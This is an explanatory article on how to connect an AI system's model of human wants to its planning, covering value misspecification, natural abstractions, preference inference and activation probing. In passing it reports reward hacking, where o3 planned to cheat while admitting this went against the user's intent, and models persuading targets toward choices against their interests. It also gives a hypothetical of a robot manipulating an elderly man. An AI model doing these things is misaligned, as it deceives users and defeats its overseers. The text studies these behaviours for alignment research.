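# Connecting an AI's model of what humans want to its planning

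## The parts: a model of people, a planner and the link between them

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. One of its problems lies in how the parts of a system fit together. An AI system that learns from text, video or its own experience picks up a great deal about people, including what they want, because wants explain much of what people do. The system may still choose its plans on quite other grounds. Making what a system knows about human wants determine which plans it chooses is the integration problem. ("Knows" is shorthand: the information is somewhere in the system, in a form that its predictions draw on.)

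Suppose a family owns a robot that can clean, order goods and do small repairs. The daughter asks it to get the house ready for a visit from her elderly father, who is unsteady on his feet. The robot correctly predicts that he would want a handrail on the stairs, but it spends the week tidying floors, shelves and cushions instead of installing one. It ranks its plans by how tidy they would leave the house, and drilling for a handrail would make the house slightly less tidy.

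The robot's world model predicts what will happen, including what the robot's own actions would cause. It predicts, for example, that wet stairs will dry in twenty minutes and that drilling into plaster will make dust. The human model is the part of the world model that represents people's beliefs, wants and behaviour, and it produced the forecast about the handrail. The boundary between the human model and the rest of the world model is loose, because representing an object often involves representing how people use it. An unsteady person holds a handrail, and a system that represented the handrail only as a length of wood on brackets could not connect it with the father.

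The planner proposes courses of action, compares their scores and picks one. The scores come from the value function, the part of an agent that rates how promising a state, a thought or a plan is. This robot's value function learned to track tidiness through reward, the number that a training process gives a system after it acts, which makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely in future. The manufacturer couldn't measure whether a home was "ready for guests", so it gave reward for something a camera could measure, the floor area free of clutter. That measure is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want, and in most homes it is a decent one. Reward is distinct from the value function and comes from outside the robot, during training. The robot may never receive any in the family's house, but its value function will still score plans there.

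In symbols, if *s* is the present state of the house, *a* a plan and *s′* a possible outcome, the robot picks

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V(s')$$

Here *P* is the world model, which contains the human model, *V* is the value function, and the planner searches for the maximum. The father's wish for a handrail is a fact inside *P*. *V* is the same whether he climbs the stairs safely or struggles, as long as the house is equally tidy.

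Few current systems have a separate model of people, planner and link between them. A large language model is a single network, and any planning it does uses the same machinery as its modelling of people. The three terms name functions, which a designer may or may not be able to locate in the system.

### Three uses of a human model

A plan can draw on a human model for forecasting, for influence or for its purpose.

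A planner can use a model of people to forecast their behaviour and plan around it. The robot predicts that the father will arrive at three and go straight upstairs to lie down, so it mops the stairs at noon. The planner can also use the model to influence what people do. To keep the upper floor tidy, the robot mentions the steep stairs while the father takes off his coat, predicting that an unsteady man will worry about them and stay on the ground floor. The remark works because the robot's model of him is accurate. The model sets the purpose of the plan when the planner scores outcomes by whether they give the father what the model predicts he wants, which leads the robot to put up a handrail.

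A human model solves the integration problem only if it sets the purpose, and making the model more accurate does not give it that role. If the robot's forecasts about the father go from right seven times in ten to right every time, *P* improves but *V* does not change. The robot gets better at timing the mopping and aiming the remark about the stairs.

People use their models of one another for influence all the time. These models, which psychologists call theory of mind, represent how perceptions, beliefs and desires combine to cause actions and feelings. Most research has treated theory of mind as a tool for prediction, but it can also be used for planning. *Planning with Theory of Mind* (Ho, Saxe and Cushman, 2022) gives the example of Harold, who wants lunch from a Lebanese food truck and wrongly believes it is still in the north car park. His friend Grace can predict that he will walk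 north, but she can also plan to send him south. She could make the prediction from correlations alone, but they could mislead her when she plans. For example, Harold uses the south door only when the truck is on the south side, so the door he uses predicts where he is going. But if Grace urged him through the south door, he would still turn north once outside. To change where he goes, she needs to know that his walk depends on his belief about where the truck is. Then she can get him to look out of the south window, where he will see the truck.

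Grace does this because she wants Harold to be happy, a wish that doesn't come from her model of him. In a harder version, she must keep the truck's location from a colleague, Luke, so she announces that there are free t-shirts in the south car park, knowing that Harold wants one and Luke does not. Ho and colleagues note that Harold's judgement of the lie will depend on whether he thinks she meant to help him or to play a prank. She could use the same knowledge of his wants, and the same sentence, for either purpose. People can also use theory of mind in this way to teach, cheer someone up, make a good impression or deceive, although the review allows that habit accounts for much of what people do to influence each other.

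*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tests language models with a game called MindGames, in which a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. The target is a scripted bot that likes, dislikes or is indifferent to each of three effects, such as faster AI development. It lacks four of the nine facts about the proposals. Learning two of the missing facts would lead it to choose the persuader's proposal, but learning all four would lead it to choose a different one. The persuader may not lie, so it has to choose which facts to reveal, and the right choice depends on what the bot values.

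In a game where players try to talk a bot into a proposal it would turn down if it had all the facts, OpenAI's o1-preview won 78% of its games when researchers showed it the bot's values and knowledge, against 22% for human players. When it had to find them out by asking, it did not beat a 10% benchmark for chance. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) repeated the game with the later model o3, which won 65% of games when shown the bot's values and 6% when not. Nearly all of o3's success therefore depended on being told what the bot wanted. The result shows how well a model can use knowledge of someone's wants for a purpose that is not theirs. It is not evidence of bad intent, because the researchers set the task.

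But the size of the effect depends on the target. Human persuaders gained nothing from seeing the bot's values (22% with them, 29% without). When people played the target, o3 won 51% of games without seeing their assigned values and did not do significantly better with them, though each condition had only 35 to 43 games. Unlike the bot, people volunteer information and respond to rhetoric, so a persuader can do well with a poor model of them.

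### Knowing what people want and acting for it

The alignment literature first used stories about wishes to illustrate the difference between knowing what people want and acting on it. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* imagines an Outcome Pump, a device that brings about whatever outcome its user specifies. The user's elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The user asks for her to end up far from the building's centre, and an explosion that throws her out would meet the request. The device also has a Regret Button and avoids futures in which the user presses it, but a burning beam that kills the user first would prevent the press too.

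The wish leaves out most of what the user wants, and Rob Bensinger's essay "The genie knows, but doesn't care" explains why a device that understands the wish is not enough. Programmers have to give a system its goal at the start, when they only partly understand human values. The system may later come to model those values thoroughly, but it will still use that knowledge to pursue its original goal. The programmers also can't add an instruction to adopt better values later, because they would have to spell out in code what counts as better. If the robot considered replacing its goal of tidiness with the father's comfort, its planner would rate that change, like any other plan, by how tidy the house would be afterwards.

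The genie in Bensinger's essay pursues the objective it was given too exactly and is indifferent only to the intention behind it, as Matthew Barnett points out in *Evaluating the Historical Value Misspecification Argument* (2023). Readers often take the essay's title to mean nearly the reverse, that the genie ignores its orders. Barnett quotes a similar point from the 2017 technical agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the research group Yudkowsky and Bensinger are associated with, that people who learn that natural selection "intended" sexual pleasure to serve reproduction do not turn against contraception as a result. In a talk that year, MIRI's Nate Soares said the critical work was to design a good process for learning values and to make sure that the part that maximises is "correctly hooked up" to the result.

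Barnett thinks that language models have made part of this work easier than MIRI's writers expected. A system can understand human values without giving people a way to use that understanding. People also need a function they can query for a sound judgement of an outcome, and he argues that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, was already close to providing one at the level of an ordinary person. Soares's reply, which Barnett quotes, is that a capable AI was always going to work out what people value and that "the hard bit is in making it care". Barnett has the stronger case on everyday outcomes, but he doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about maximising human value, and the judgement still has to be linked to the planner. Later models have shown that a system can recognise what a user wants and still plan against it. According to METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), after OpenAI's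 o3 had planned to cheat on a programming task, testers asked it whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" ten times out of ten.

Language models weaken one step in Bensinger's argument, his assumption that programmers must fix the goal before the system understands much. *How Human-Like Do Safe AI Motivations Need to Be?* grants that a system can know what "helpfulness" or "honesty" means without being motivated by it, but adds that training on human writing plausibly gives present systems such concepts very early. If so, a system can have these concepts before later training determines its goals, and designers have something to connect to its planning.

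Researchers have begun to measure where models fail to turn knowledge into action. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares a model's accuracy on questions about what a person believes, feels or intends with its accuracy on questions that require it to apply that knowledge, for instance to predict behaviour or evaluate an action. The gap is the difference between the two. A robot could answer all of these questions correctly and still plan only for tidiness, because they test what it knows rather than what it plans for.

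Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, measured action directly. They divide an agent into its beliefs about the current state, its preferences over outcomes and a decision mechanism that turns the two into an action. Their agent was the language model gpt-oss-20b, which had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small grid. For each action *a* they computed

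$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\,[g(T(s,a'))] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\,[g(T(s,a))]$$

where *q* is the agent's belief about where things stand, which they estimated from the network's internal activations, *g* is the value of a state, which they inferred from the agent's own choices, and *T(s, a)* is the state that the action leads to. *R* is the expected value that the agent gave up by not taking the best action under its own beliefs and values. Over 3,194 decisions it averaged 0.467 when the researchers forced an immediate answer and 0.268 when the model reasoned first. In three cases the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and chose to walk into it anyway.

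These figures are rough. The agent had four possible actions, and the inferred values predicted 29% of its actions in held-out states before reasoning and 45% after, so *g* is a weak guide to what the agent prefers. The beliefs were also about a key and a door rather than what anyone wants. The decomposition still helps locate the robot's fault, which is of a different kind. The robot's *R* is zero because tidying is the best plan by the score it has. A planner that consistently pursues the wrong thing will pass a test of whether its actions fit its beliefs and values.

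### The jobs, in order

For the system to put up the handrail for the right reason, its designers first have to decide what it should look for. "What the father wants" could mean what he would ask for or what he would choose after thinking it over, and these differ if he is too proud to ask for a handrail. The meaning the designers choose is the target concept. Whether a learned model contains it depends partly on whether human wants are a natural abstraction, a summary that many different learners would form on their own.

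Then they have to find the target concept, which means specifying which part of the learned model it is. They might read it from the system's memory, reach it through descriptions and questions, or pick it out with examples. Next, they have to connect it to the planner, so that the planner's score comes from the concept and the system pursues what the concept represents.

A connected concept needs protection from the planner's search for the highest-scoring plan, because some plans will score high only because the model of the father is wrong about something. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a proxy to become a worse measure of what it stands for when it is strongly optimised.

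Finally, the designers have to check the link and keep checking it as the system learns. A handrail on the stairs by Friday would be weak evidence that the link works, because a robot that scored its plans by the daughter's praise would also have installed one.

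## Whether "what humans want" exists as something to find

Designers can connect a robot's planner to "what the father wants" only if some part of its learned model corresponds to those words. Researchers disagree about whether the model must contain such a part. Some think that learning about the world tends to lead to the concept of what someone wants, much as it leads to the concept of a tree. Others think that wants exist only within a particular way of describing people, so designers have to choose that description before there is anything to find.

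### The natural abstraction argument

The alignment researcher John Wentworth set out the more hopeful view in *Alignment By Default* (2020). He starts with a simulation of every molecule in a group of people, which uses no concepts at all. It could predict anything those people would say or do, including everything that depends on their values, so in one sense it contains the values. But a programmer who wanted a machine to serve what those people want would have to specify which features of the molecules make up their wants, and nothing in the simulation marks those features out. Wentworth calls the missing piece the embedding, meaning how the values are represented in the low-level model. Even a model that predicts perfectly therefore doesn't point to the values until someone specifies the embedding.

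A molecule-level simulation of a forest also contains every tree without labeling any of them. Yet neural networks trained only to predict do form simple representations of trees. In some networks, a single neuron responds to trees; in others, a direction in the activations of a few neurons does. Wentworth notes that this happens across a fair variety of architectures and datasets, so a quirk of one network can't explain it.

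His explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction. Most facts about a tree make no difference at a distance. The exact position of a molecule in the bark affects the air next to it, but the random motion of the air between the tree and an observer wipes out the effect. A much shorter summary, with such things as the tree's height and species, keeps what still matters far away. If *x* is the exact state of the tree, *y* is anything far away and *f(x)* is the summary, then

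$$P(y \mid x) \approx P(y \mid f(x))$$

The abstraction is natural if roughly the same *f* works for almost any choice of *y*. A simulation with unlimited capacity can store all of *x*, so it doesn't need *f*. A real network has limited capacity and must use something like *f(x)* instead, and different networks with the same limitation should arrive at similar summaries.

Evolution assembled human values from whatever rules of thumb helped people's ancestors to reproduce, so they may seem too messy to be a natural abstraction. Wentworth replies that a tree is also messy inside, but the concept "tree" still summarises its effects at a distance. He takes "human" to be the same kind of abstraction, with values as part of the information it summarises, just as a branching pattern is part of the information about a tree. The father's wish for something to hold on the stairs fits this description.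 It affects what he says on the telephone and which invitations he accepts, so someone predicting those things needs to know about the wish but can ignore the state of each of his neurons.

Wentworth gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for predictive power, including neural networks, would end up with a simple embedding of human values. He was mainly unsure how to treat properties of natural abstractions, as opposed to the abstractions themselves, and whether natural abstraction was the right way to think about the subject. He gave only about a 10% chance that ordinary AI development would produce an aligned system, which would also require an argument about noisy training data to hold.

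The step from trees to values is the least secure part of the argument, because the evidence about neurons concerns visible objects, whereas a value is a property of a person that can't be seen. In a later comment on another researcher's review of the idea, Wentworth said that his 70% estimate had been for the *inputs* to human values, the things people care about, and that he would now say at least 85%. He was less sure that "human values" are themselves a natural abstraction, mainly because values can differ widely between cultures. The claim about inputs is narrower than the one in the essay, which worded its estimate as being about human values.

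A robot might learn the concepts "handrail", "falling" and "independence" from almost any training on human life. To choose a plan, it also needs to know how much independence the father would give up for how much safety, and it can't learn that from a shared list of things people care about.

### The level at which people want things

Charlie Steiner, who also writes on alignment, doubts that learners will converge as Wentworth hopes. He starts from the intentional stance, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for predicting something by treating it as having beliefs and desires. People constantly take this stance towards one another, but a machine that predicts well by other means doesn't need to. Steiner therefore thinks designers must give it an artificial intentional stance, a framework that leads from raw sensory data to reasoning about people who want things.

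His example in *The AI is the model* is his own wish to go to the gym. Suppose the AI's native ontology, his term for the model it uses to make its best predictions, describes the world as atoms. The designers want it to look at certain atoms and see "Charlie wants to go to the gym". They might try to add one rule, that this clump of atoms is an agent with desires, and leave the rest of the model alone.

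But then the AI cannot represent what Charlie desires, because no particular arrangement of atoms is what he wants. He would be satisfied if he arrived by bus or on foot, or if the gym had replaced its treadmills since his last visit, but not if someone carried him into the lobby unconscious, even though his atoms would then be in the right building. These cases differ because of what he means by "go" and "gym", and both ideas belong to the same human-scale description as "wants". Steiner writes that "abstraction is contagious", meaning that an AI that describes Charlie at that level has to describe the gym at that level too.

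Steiner compares a model of someone's wants to an umwelt, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term for the world as an organism models it. A tick's umwelt consists largely of things to climb and mammals, which it detects by smell and body temperature. A model of someone's wants likewise has to include the world as that person divides it up. This makes it harder to treat the concept of what humans want as a small item stored in one place. Steiner also argues that values can't be cleanly separated from planning.

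Training for better prediction will not necessarily give a system this way of seeing people. If modelling people as atoms predicts best, training will push the system towards that. Wentworth says that limits on memory would push it towards summaries, but Steiner doubts that those limits favour a single summary. People's psychological theories about each other have changed over history, and people managed to predict one another with all of them. He thinks the system needs information from humans about how humans think of humans. It also needs the right amount of detail, because a very fine-grained model of a person no longer represents someone with beliefs and desires.

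Steiner draws a stronger conclusion from this. A cluster of atoms has preferences only when someone models it in a particular way, and those preferences are part of the model rather than the atoms. Once designers have fixed a model of humans and a procedure for learning values, there are no further "actual preferences" against which the AI could check its answer. On this view, the task has always been to "model humans as they want to be modeled". A milder position is that people do have preferences, but these conflict, so any single consistent account of them is an approximation.

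In *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, jbkjr (2021) similarly claims that whether a system is an agent depends on the observer. Gordon Seidoh Worley replied in a comment that the same is true of whether anything "is" anything. If he is right, this does little to weaken Wentworth's position, because whether something is a tree would also depend on the observer, and networks form a concept of trees anyway. A designer needs to know how much the descriptions that predict people's behavior well differ in the wants they attribute to people. If they differ a lot, better prediction won't show the designer which description to use.

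### Opposite wants behind the same behaviour

Two accounts of what a person wants can fit the same behaviour and still differ as much as possible. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) studies what an observer can learn about a person's preferences from behaviour. It describes the person with a policy π, which gives the action he would take in every state, and a reward function *R*, which scores actions by how well they serve what he wants. (This "reward" describes his wants and is unrelated to the robot's training signal.) A planner *p*, which contains all his good sense and biases, turns the reward function into the policy. A pair (*p*, *R*) explains the person if *p(R)* = π. The observer already knows π completely, so watching for longer would add nothing.

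Suppose that the father climbs the stairs slowly, with one hand on the wall. The obvious explanation is that he wants to reach the top safely and is fairly good at choosing how. But he might want to fall, and be so bad at getting what he wants that he always picks whatever serves the wish worst. He would then climb in exactly the same way. If −*p* is the planner that treats every reward function as its opposite, the two reversals cancel:

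$$(-p)(-R) = p(-(-R)) = p(R) = \pi$$

Every explanation of behaviour has a counterpart like this, with the wants reversed. The father might also want nothing and climb as he does from fixed habit. His planner then produces π whatever the reward function is, so the reward function can be zero everywhere. All three accounts make the same predictions on every staircase, but a robot trying to help him would act differently under each. It would put up a handrail under the sensible account, loosen the carpet under the reversed account, and have no reason to do anything under the habit account.

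Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest theory that fits the data, as scientists usually do, does not help here. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. A program that produces an explanation (*p*, *R*) needs only a few more instructions to apply *p* to *R* and produce the policy π, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy itself. The habit account adds very little to the policy, so it is about as simple as an explanation can be.

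Another account close to that minimum makes the father perfectly rational by assuming that he wants to do precisely what he does:

$$R_\pi(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(s) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

His planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. On this account, if he reaches for the wall too late, he wanted to reach too late. Simplicity also can't distinguish the sensible account from its reversal, because flipping two signs adds almost nothing to the length of a program.

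The sensible account is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to state where a person's reasoning goes wrong and by how much. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy includes this behaviour without marking it as a mistake. People also disagree, both between and within cultures, about what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann offer informal support for their conjecture that the sensible account is longer. They prove the claims about the simple accounts and the reversed ones, assuming that the programming language can express steps such as flipping a sign in little code. Counting a program's running time as well as its length still does not favour the sensible account.

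Their remedy is to add what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which wants are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. People must already share some of these assumptions, since they judge one another's wants all the time and often agree. The assumption that a person usually acts in ways that further his wants is enough to dismiss the father who longs to fall.

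A poker hand illustrates how such assumptions work and what an observer might gain from knowing how a person reasons. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that he probably will. Calling is rational in both cases, even though the two rewards are exact opposites.

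An observer could settle the matter by watching Alice play when she knows Bob's hand, provided that she acts rationally on what she knows. Reading her decision procedure might settle it too. If she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above one half, she wants the money. If she estimates it from Bob's manner and calls when it is *below* one half, she wants to lose. But the observer has to be sure that the quantity labelled "chance of winning" really is one, and nothing in a brain or a neural network comes with a label, so this is Wentworth's problem of pointing again.

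Language models are in a somewhat better position than the observer in the theorem, because human writing contains people's interpretations of one another as well as their actions. Almost nobody writes that a careful old man on a staircase is trying to fall. A model that learns to predict such writing will learn to reproduce its normative assumptions. Under the theorem, these interpretations are still only behaviour, so treating them as evidence of what people want is a further normative assumption, though a reasonable one. It rules out the reversed father and the father of pure habit, but it helps less where human interpreters disagree, for instance over whether the father's pride should count for more than his safety.

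### Rival concepts of what someone wants

With the absurd accounts gone, several sensible concepts remain, and a model that has learned a lot about people may hold all of them.

One definition of what a person wants is what they choose, which economists call revealed preference. The father has never bought a handrail for his own stairs, so by this standard he doesn't want one. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, argues that choices are a poor definition of values because they leave out everything that happens inside the chooser. He describes a test in which a child points to a tray with five treats or a tray with two and receives the tray she did *not* point to. Three-year-olds often point to the five even though they understand the rule, so judged by their choices, they want fewer treats. A drug addict may likewise choose a drug while wishing he didn't want it.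 Choices can also be manipulated. Armstrong and Mindermann mention that a system could show people manipulative advertisements and conclude from the sales that they really like the products.

Asking people avoids some of these errors. The addict can say he would rather not want the drug. But the father says he manages perfectly well, and people are often wrong about their own values even when pride is not involved. *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* cites as everyday evidence that people are disappointed when they get something they thought they wanted, or decide that an old ambition was never really theirs.

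A system might instead track how people feel in the moment. Wanting something and liking it depend on distinct processes in the brain, and an intervention can suppress one without affecting the other, so there is again more than one candidate. Sotala's preliminary guess is that liking is the better guide to what matters to people, because wanting without liking resembles compulsion. The father might dislike the sight of a handrail and still feel relief each time he gripped it.

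The remaining candidate is what a person would endorse on reflection. *We Don't Know Our Own Values* gives the example of a diner who enjoys his first plate of escamoles and then learns that they are ant larvae. He thinks less of the dish because he feels disgust, then more of it when he learns that it is healthy. On reflection, he attributes the disgust to a built-in aversion to eating insects, which is weak evidence about his values, and partly sets it aside. On this account, a person's values are a structure in the mind. He has beliefs about them that he can revise, and his pleasant and unpleasant reactions are evidence. Reflection can then get the answer right or wrong, which is hard to reconcile with Steiner's claim that there are no actual preferences left to check.

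Reflection is also the best way to handle new situations, and a capable planner will create many of them. Sotala gives the example of American property law, which traditionally gave landowners control of the air above their land to an indefinite height. Aeroplanes made that unworkable, so Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. To predict what landowners would accept once flight was possible, someone would have needed to know why they cared about the air above their land, not just that they preferred unlimited ownership.

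But there may be no single answer to what he would endorse on reflection. In studies that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the order of the questions changed what people said about their own values, and some people reversed their view of what was rational after hearing an argument. The father might eventually accept a handrail if his daughter raised the subject after a stumble, but refuse it permanently if a doctor raised it first.

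These concepts usually agree. Someone who is cold typically reaches for a blanket, says they want one, enjoys it and doesn't regret using it. A system can therefore easily appear to have learned one of these concepts when it has learned another.

### How well language models predict preferences

If learners converged on a common model of human wants, different language models should give similar accounts of what people prefer. Huang and Diggans (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, tested this by repeatedly sampling preferences about air travel, restaurants and consumer products from nine open-weight models to see what distribution each produced. Each model was consistent with itself, and its most probable answers stabilized quickly. There was little consensus between models, even on the most probable answers, and the choice of model affected the results more than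 the wording of the prompt did.

This counts against the idea that any sufficiently capable model will arrive at the same picture of people's preferences, but it counts less against natural abstractions. Two models could share the concept of a traveller who prefers a short flight to a cheap one and still disagree about how many travellers are like that. Roughly this pattern would follow from Wentworth's later position that the things people care about are more surely natural than the values people place on them.

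A single model's account of what people want can also change with the language of the prompt. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) compared two language models' simulations of risky decisions with survey answers from people in Sydney, Dhaka, Hong Kong and Nanjing. For the two Chinese cities, both models were further from the survey answers when prompted in Chinese than in English, although Chinese is closer to the respondents' everyday language. The language of the prompt presumably does not affect a respondent's appetite for risk, so some of what these models produce reflects the prompt instead of the person.

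Predicting individuals is a harder test, and the best-known results sound impressive. Park and colleagues built simulated versions of 1,052 Americans from two-hour interviews. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) recounts that the simulations matched people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers when they retook it two weeks later. Simulations built from demographic facts alone reached about 70%.

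Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, found much less when they asked new kinds of question. Each of their "digital twins" was a language model, GPT-4.1 in the main runs, given one person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, reasoning, economic preferences and background. The researchers then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies and asked the twins the same questions. The studies covered 164 outcomes, including attitudes toward hiring algorithms and willingness to share a news article. To calculate accuracy for each outcome, the researchers divided the average gap between person and twin by the width of the scale and subtracted the result from one. For example, a twin that answers 6 on a seven-point scale when the person answers 5 scores 0.833. They also measured the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's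 answers, which shows how well the twins predict who will answer higher than others.

| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographic facts only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Most of the accuracy came from knowledge about people in general. Giving the model hundreds of a person's answers raised accuracy by 0.014 over giving it no information about that person, and the advantage over using demographic facts was not statistically significant. The personal answers did improve the correlation, but only to 0.197, which is still low. The twins' answers also varied less than real people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, they were closer to the model's answers without personal information than to the answers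 of the people they were supposed to imitate.

Some of the contrast with the earlier study comes from the measures. Random answers already score 0.629 for accuracy here, so a model can score highly while predicting little that is specific to the individual. Park and colleagues also calculated each correlation across one person's answers, so a model can do well by predicting which statements nearly everyone agrees with. Peng and colleagues add that nobody outside the original team can check how closely the interviews overlapped with the survey questions, because the data are not public. They also tested other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the best correlation from any set-up was 0.232. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

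Both studies score predicted answers, which at best reflect only some of the rival concepts. A weak correlation does not show that a model lacks the concept of wanting, nor would a strong one show that it has the concept, since Wentworth's simulation of molecules could pass every such test. The errors are still informative. The twins tended to answer factual questions perfectly where people did not, and they chose the textbook answer more often. In one study they failed to reproduce two familiar effects in which adding an option changes which of the others people pick. But when researchers tested a well-known bias with the classic experiment, the twins showed it more strongly than people did, probably because the model's training data described it.

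In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the models have the wrong planner for the people they imitate, which leads to mistakes about what those people want. A robot that overestimates the father's judgement will take his refusal of a handrail as good evidence that he doesn't want one.

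## Reading the concept from the system's memory

Designers can start looking for the target concept where the system stores what it knows. How far they get depends on the format. A robot might store the father's wishes as entries in a table, a page of notes, or patterns in a neural network, and each allows a different kind of search.

### Tables, notes and networks

Explicit records are the easiest to search. A preference table lists each thing the father likes or dislikes, with a number for how strongly. A knowledge graph stores named items with labelled links between them. For example, a link marked "dislikes" could run from "father" to "looking frail", and another marked "suggests" from "walking stick" to "looking frail". A program can follow these two links to work out why he left his stick at home.

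A planner can refer to an entry by name. If the table gives item *i* the weight *wᵢ*, and *xᵢ(s′)* is 1 when the outcome *s′* contains that item and 0 otherwise, the value function is

$$V(s') = \sum_i w_i\, x_i(s')$$

The designers can read every weight and correct a wrong one. But the table holds only what somebody entered. The father might accept a handrail in dark wood that looks like part of the staircase, but the table may give "handrail" a low weight and have no entry for that kind. The table also doesn't define its names, so something else has to decide whether a rope along the wall counts as a handrail. In a robot that sees through cameras, that is usually a neural network. So instead of searching the network once for what the father wants, the designers have to search it many times for simpler things.

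Some agents built on language models keep a profile of the user in ordinary sentences. The robot's might contain the line "Unsteady on stairs; turned down a walking stick last year because it made him feel old." The daughter can read and correct this, and it preserves a reason that the table would have dropped. The profile still lacks anything the agent didn't write down, and when the agent later shortens its notes, it may keep the refusal and lose the reason. A planner can't add up sentences, so it has to use a language model to judge how well a proposed plan fits the notes. That judgment depends heavily on how the model interprets "made him feel old". The model may also form an impression of the father from the way he talks and act on it without adding it to the profile.

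A neural network keeps its lasting knowledge in its weights, the numbers that training sets and that stay fixed while the network runs. A designer can't look up the father's view of handrails at a particular place in the weights, so designers usually inspect the activations, the numbers the network computes for a particular input. In a language model with eight billion weights, each layer typically produces about 4,000 activations for every token (a word or piece of a word). To find a piece of knowledge, designers have to give the network an input that makes it use that knowledge, such as a story about the father on the stairs. The activations can carry detail that nobody would have put in a table or a note, but they are unlabeled. A planner could use a pattern in them as part of its score once someone has worked out what the pattern represents.

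### From examples to a direction

Researchers often look for a direction in the activations that corresponds to a concept. A direction *w* is a list of numbers the same length as the activation *h*. Multiplying the two lists position by position and adding the results gives a score, *w · h*, for how strongly *h* points in the direction *w*.

A linear probe learns its direction from labelled examples. The designers might write a thousand short stories, half of which end with a person getting what he wanted. They run each story through the network, record the activation *h* at the last token of a chosen layer and label it 1 or 0. Then they adjust *w* and a constant *b* until

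$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

is close to 1 for the positive stories and close to 0 for the others. Finally, they test the probe on stories that it was not fitted to. If it does well, the activations contain information that separates the two groups, in a form that a very simple formula can extract. The network itself may make no use of that information.

A difference-of-means direction takes less work. The designers average the activations over the positive examples, average them over the negative ones and subtract:

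$$\Delta\mu = \mu_{\text{positive}} - \mu_{\text{negative}}$$

Whatever the two groups share tends to cancel, and whatever separates them on average remains.

Both methods find only concepts that somebody thought to label. A sparse autoencoder looks for concepts without labels. It is a small extra network that learns to rebuild each activation from a large set of directions *dᵢ*, called features, using only a few at a time:

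$$h \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i, \qquad \text{minimising } \Big\|h - \sum_i f_i\, d_i\Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises the use of many features, with *λ* setting how heavily. Once the autoencoder has been trained on activations from a large amount of text, it assigns each feature a strength *fᵢ* on any new input. People then have to work out what each feature represents, usually by reading the passages where it is strongest. One feature might respond to people making requests and another to relief after danger. The autoencoder may find no single feature for what a person wants, because its training rewards compact reconstruction and does not specifically favour features for human wants.

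### The concept and the words for it

Designers who want a concept that covers people in general might look for "human flourishing". They could show the system many videos and record its activations whenever a character says those words. The resulting pattern might represent human flourishing, but it might instead represent a person saying "human flourishing", or a person saying it in a video.

A simplified case shows how the confusion arises. Suppose that an activation has only two numbers. The first is 1 if the people in a scene are flourishing, and the second is 1 if someone uses the phrase. In the positive examples people flourish and a narrator remarks on it, so these average (1, 1). The negative examples have neither and average (0, 0). The difference of means is

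$$\Delta\mu = (1,1) - (0,0) = (1,1)$$

In one new film, a politician promises human flourishing to a ruined town. The film's activation is (0, 1), which scores 0 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 1. In another, a village thrives and nobody remarks on it. That film's activation is (1, 0), which also scores 1. A planner that used this score would gain as much from a speech as from a thriving village, and the speech is easier to produce.

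More examples of the same kind would not help. As long as flourishing and the phrase always appear together, a probe can settle on (1, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) and classify every example correctly. The designers need contrast pairs, which are examples that differ in the concept and match in everything else. If a narrator uses the phrase in both scenes but people flourish in only one, the difference is

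$$(1,1) - (0,1) = (1,0)$$

The ruined town now scores 0 and the village scores 1.

Real activations have thousands of numbers, and the phrase is only one of the things that tend to accompany flourishing on film, along with sunshine, smiling faces and the fact that the scene is a film. A contrast pair controls only for the features that the designers thought to hold fixed. The designers also need a way to judge, without relying on the narrator, which scenes really show flourishing.

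The same problem appears when researchers look for a language model's picture of its user. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, compared probes trained on two kinds of text. The first kind was an unrelated task preceded by a sentence containing an explicit cue about the user, such as their education. The second kind was natural conversations and adversarial prompts, in which the model had to infer such things from context. They measured success by macro-F1, which penalizes both false alarms and misses and equals 1 when every classification is right.

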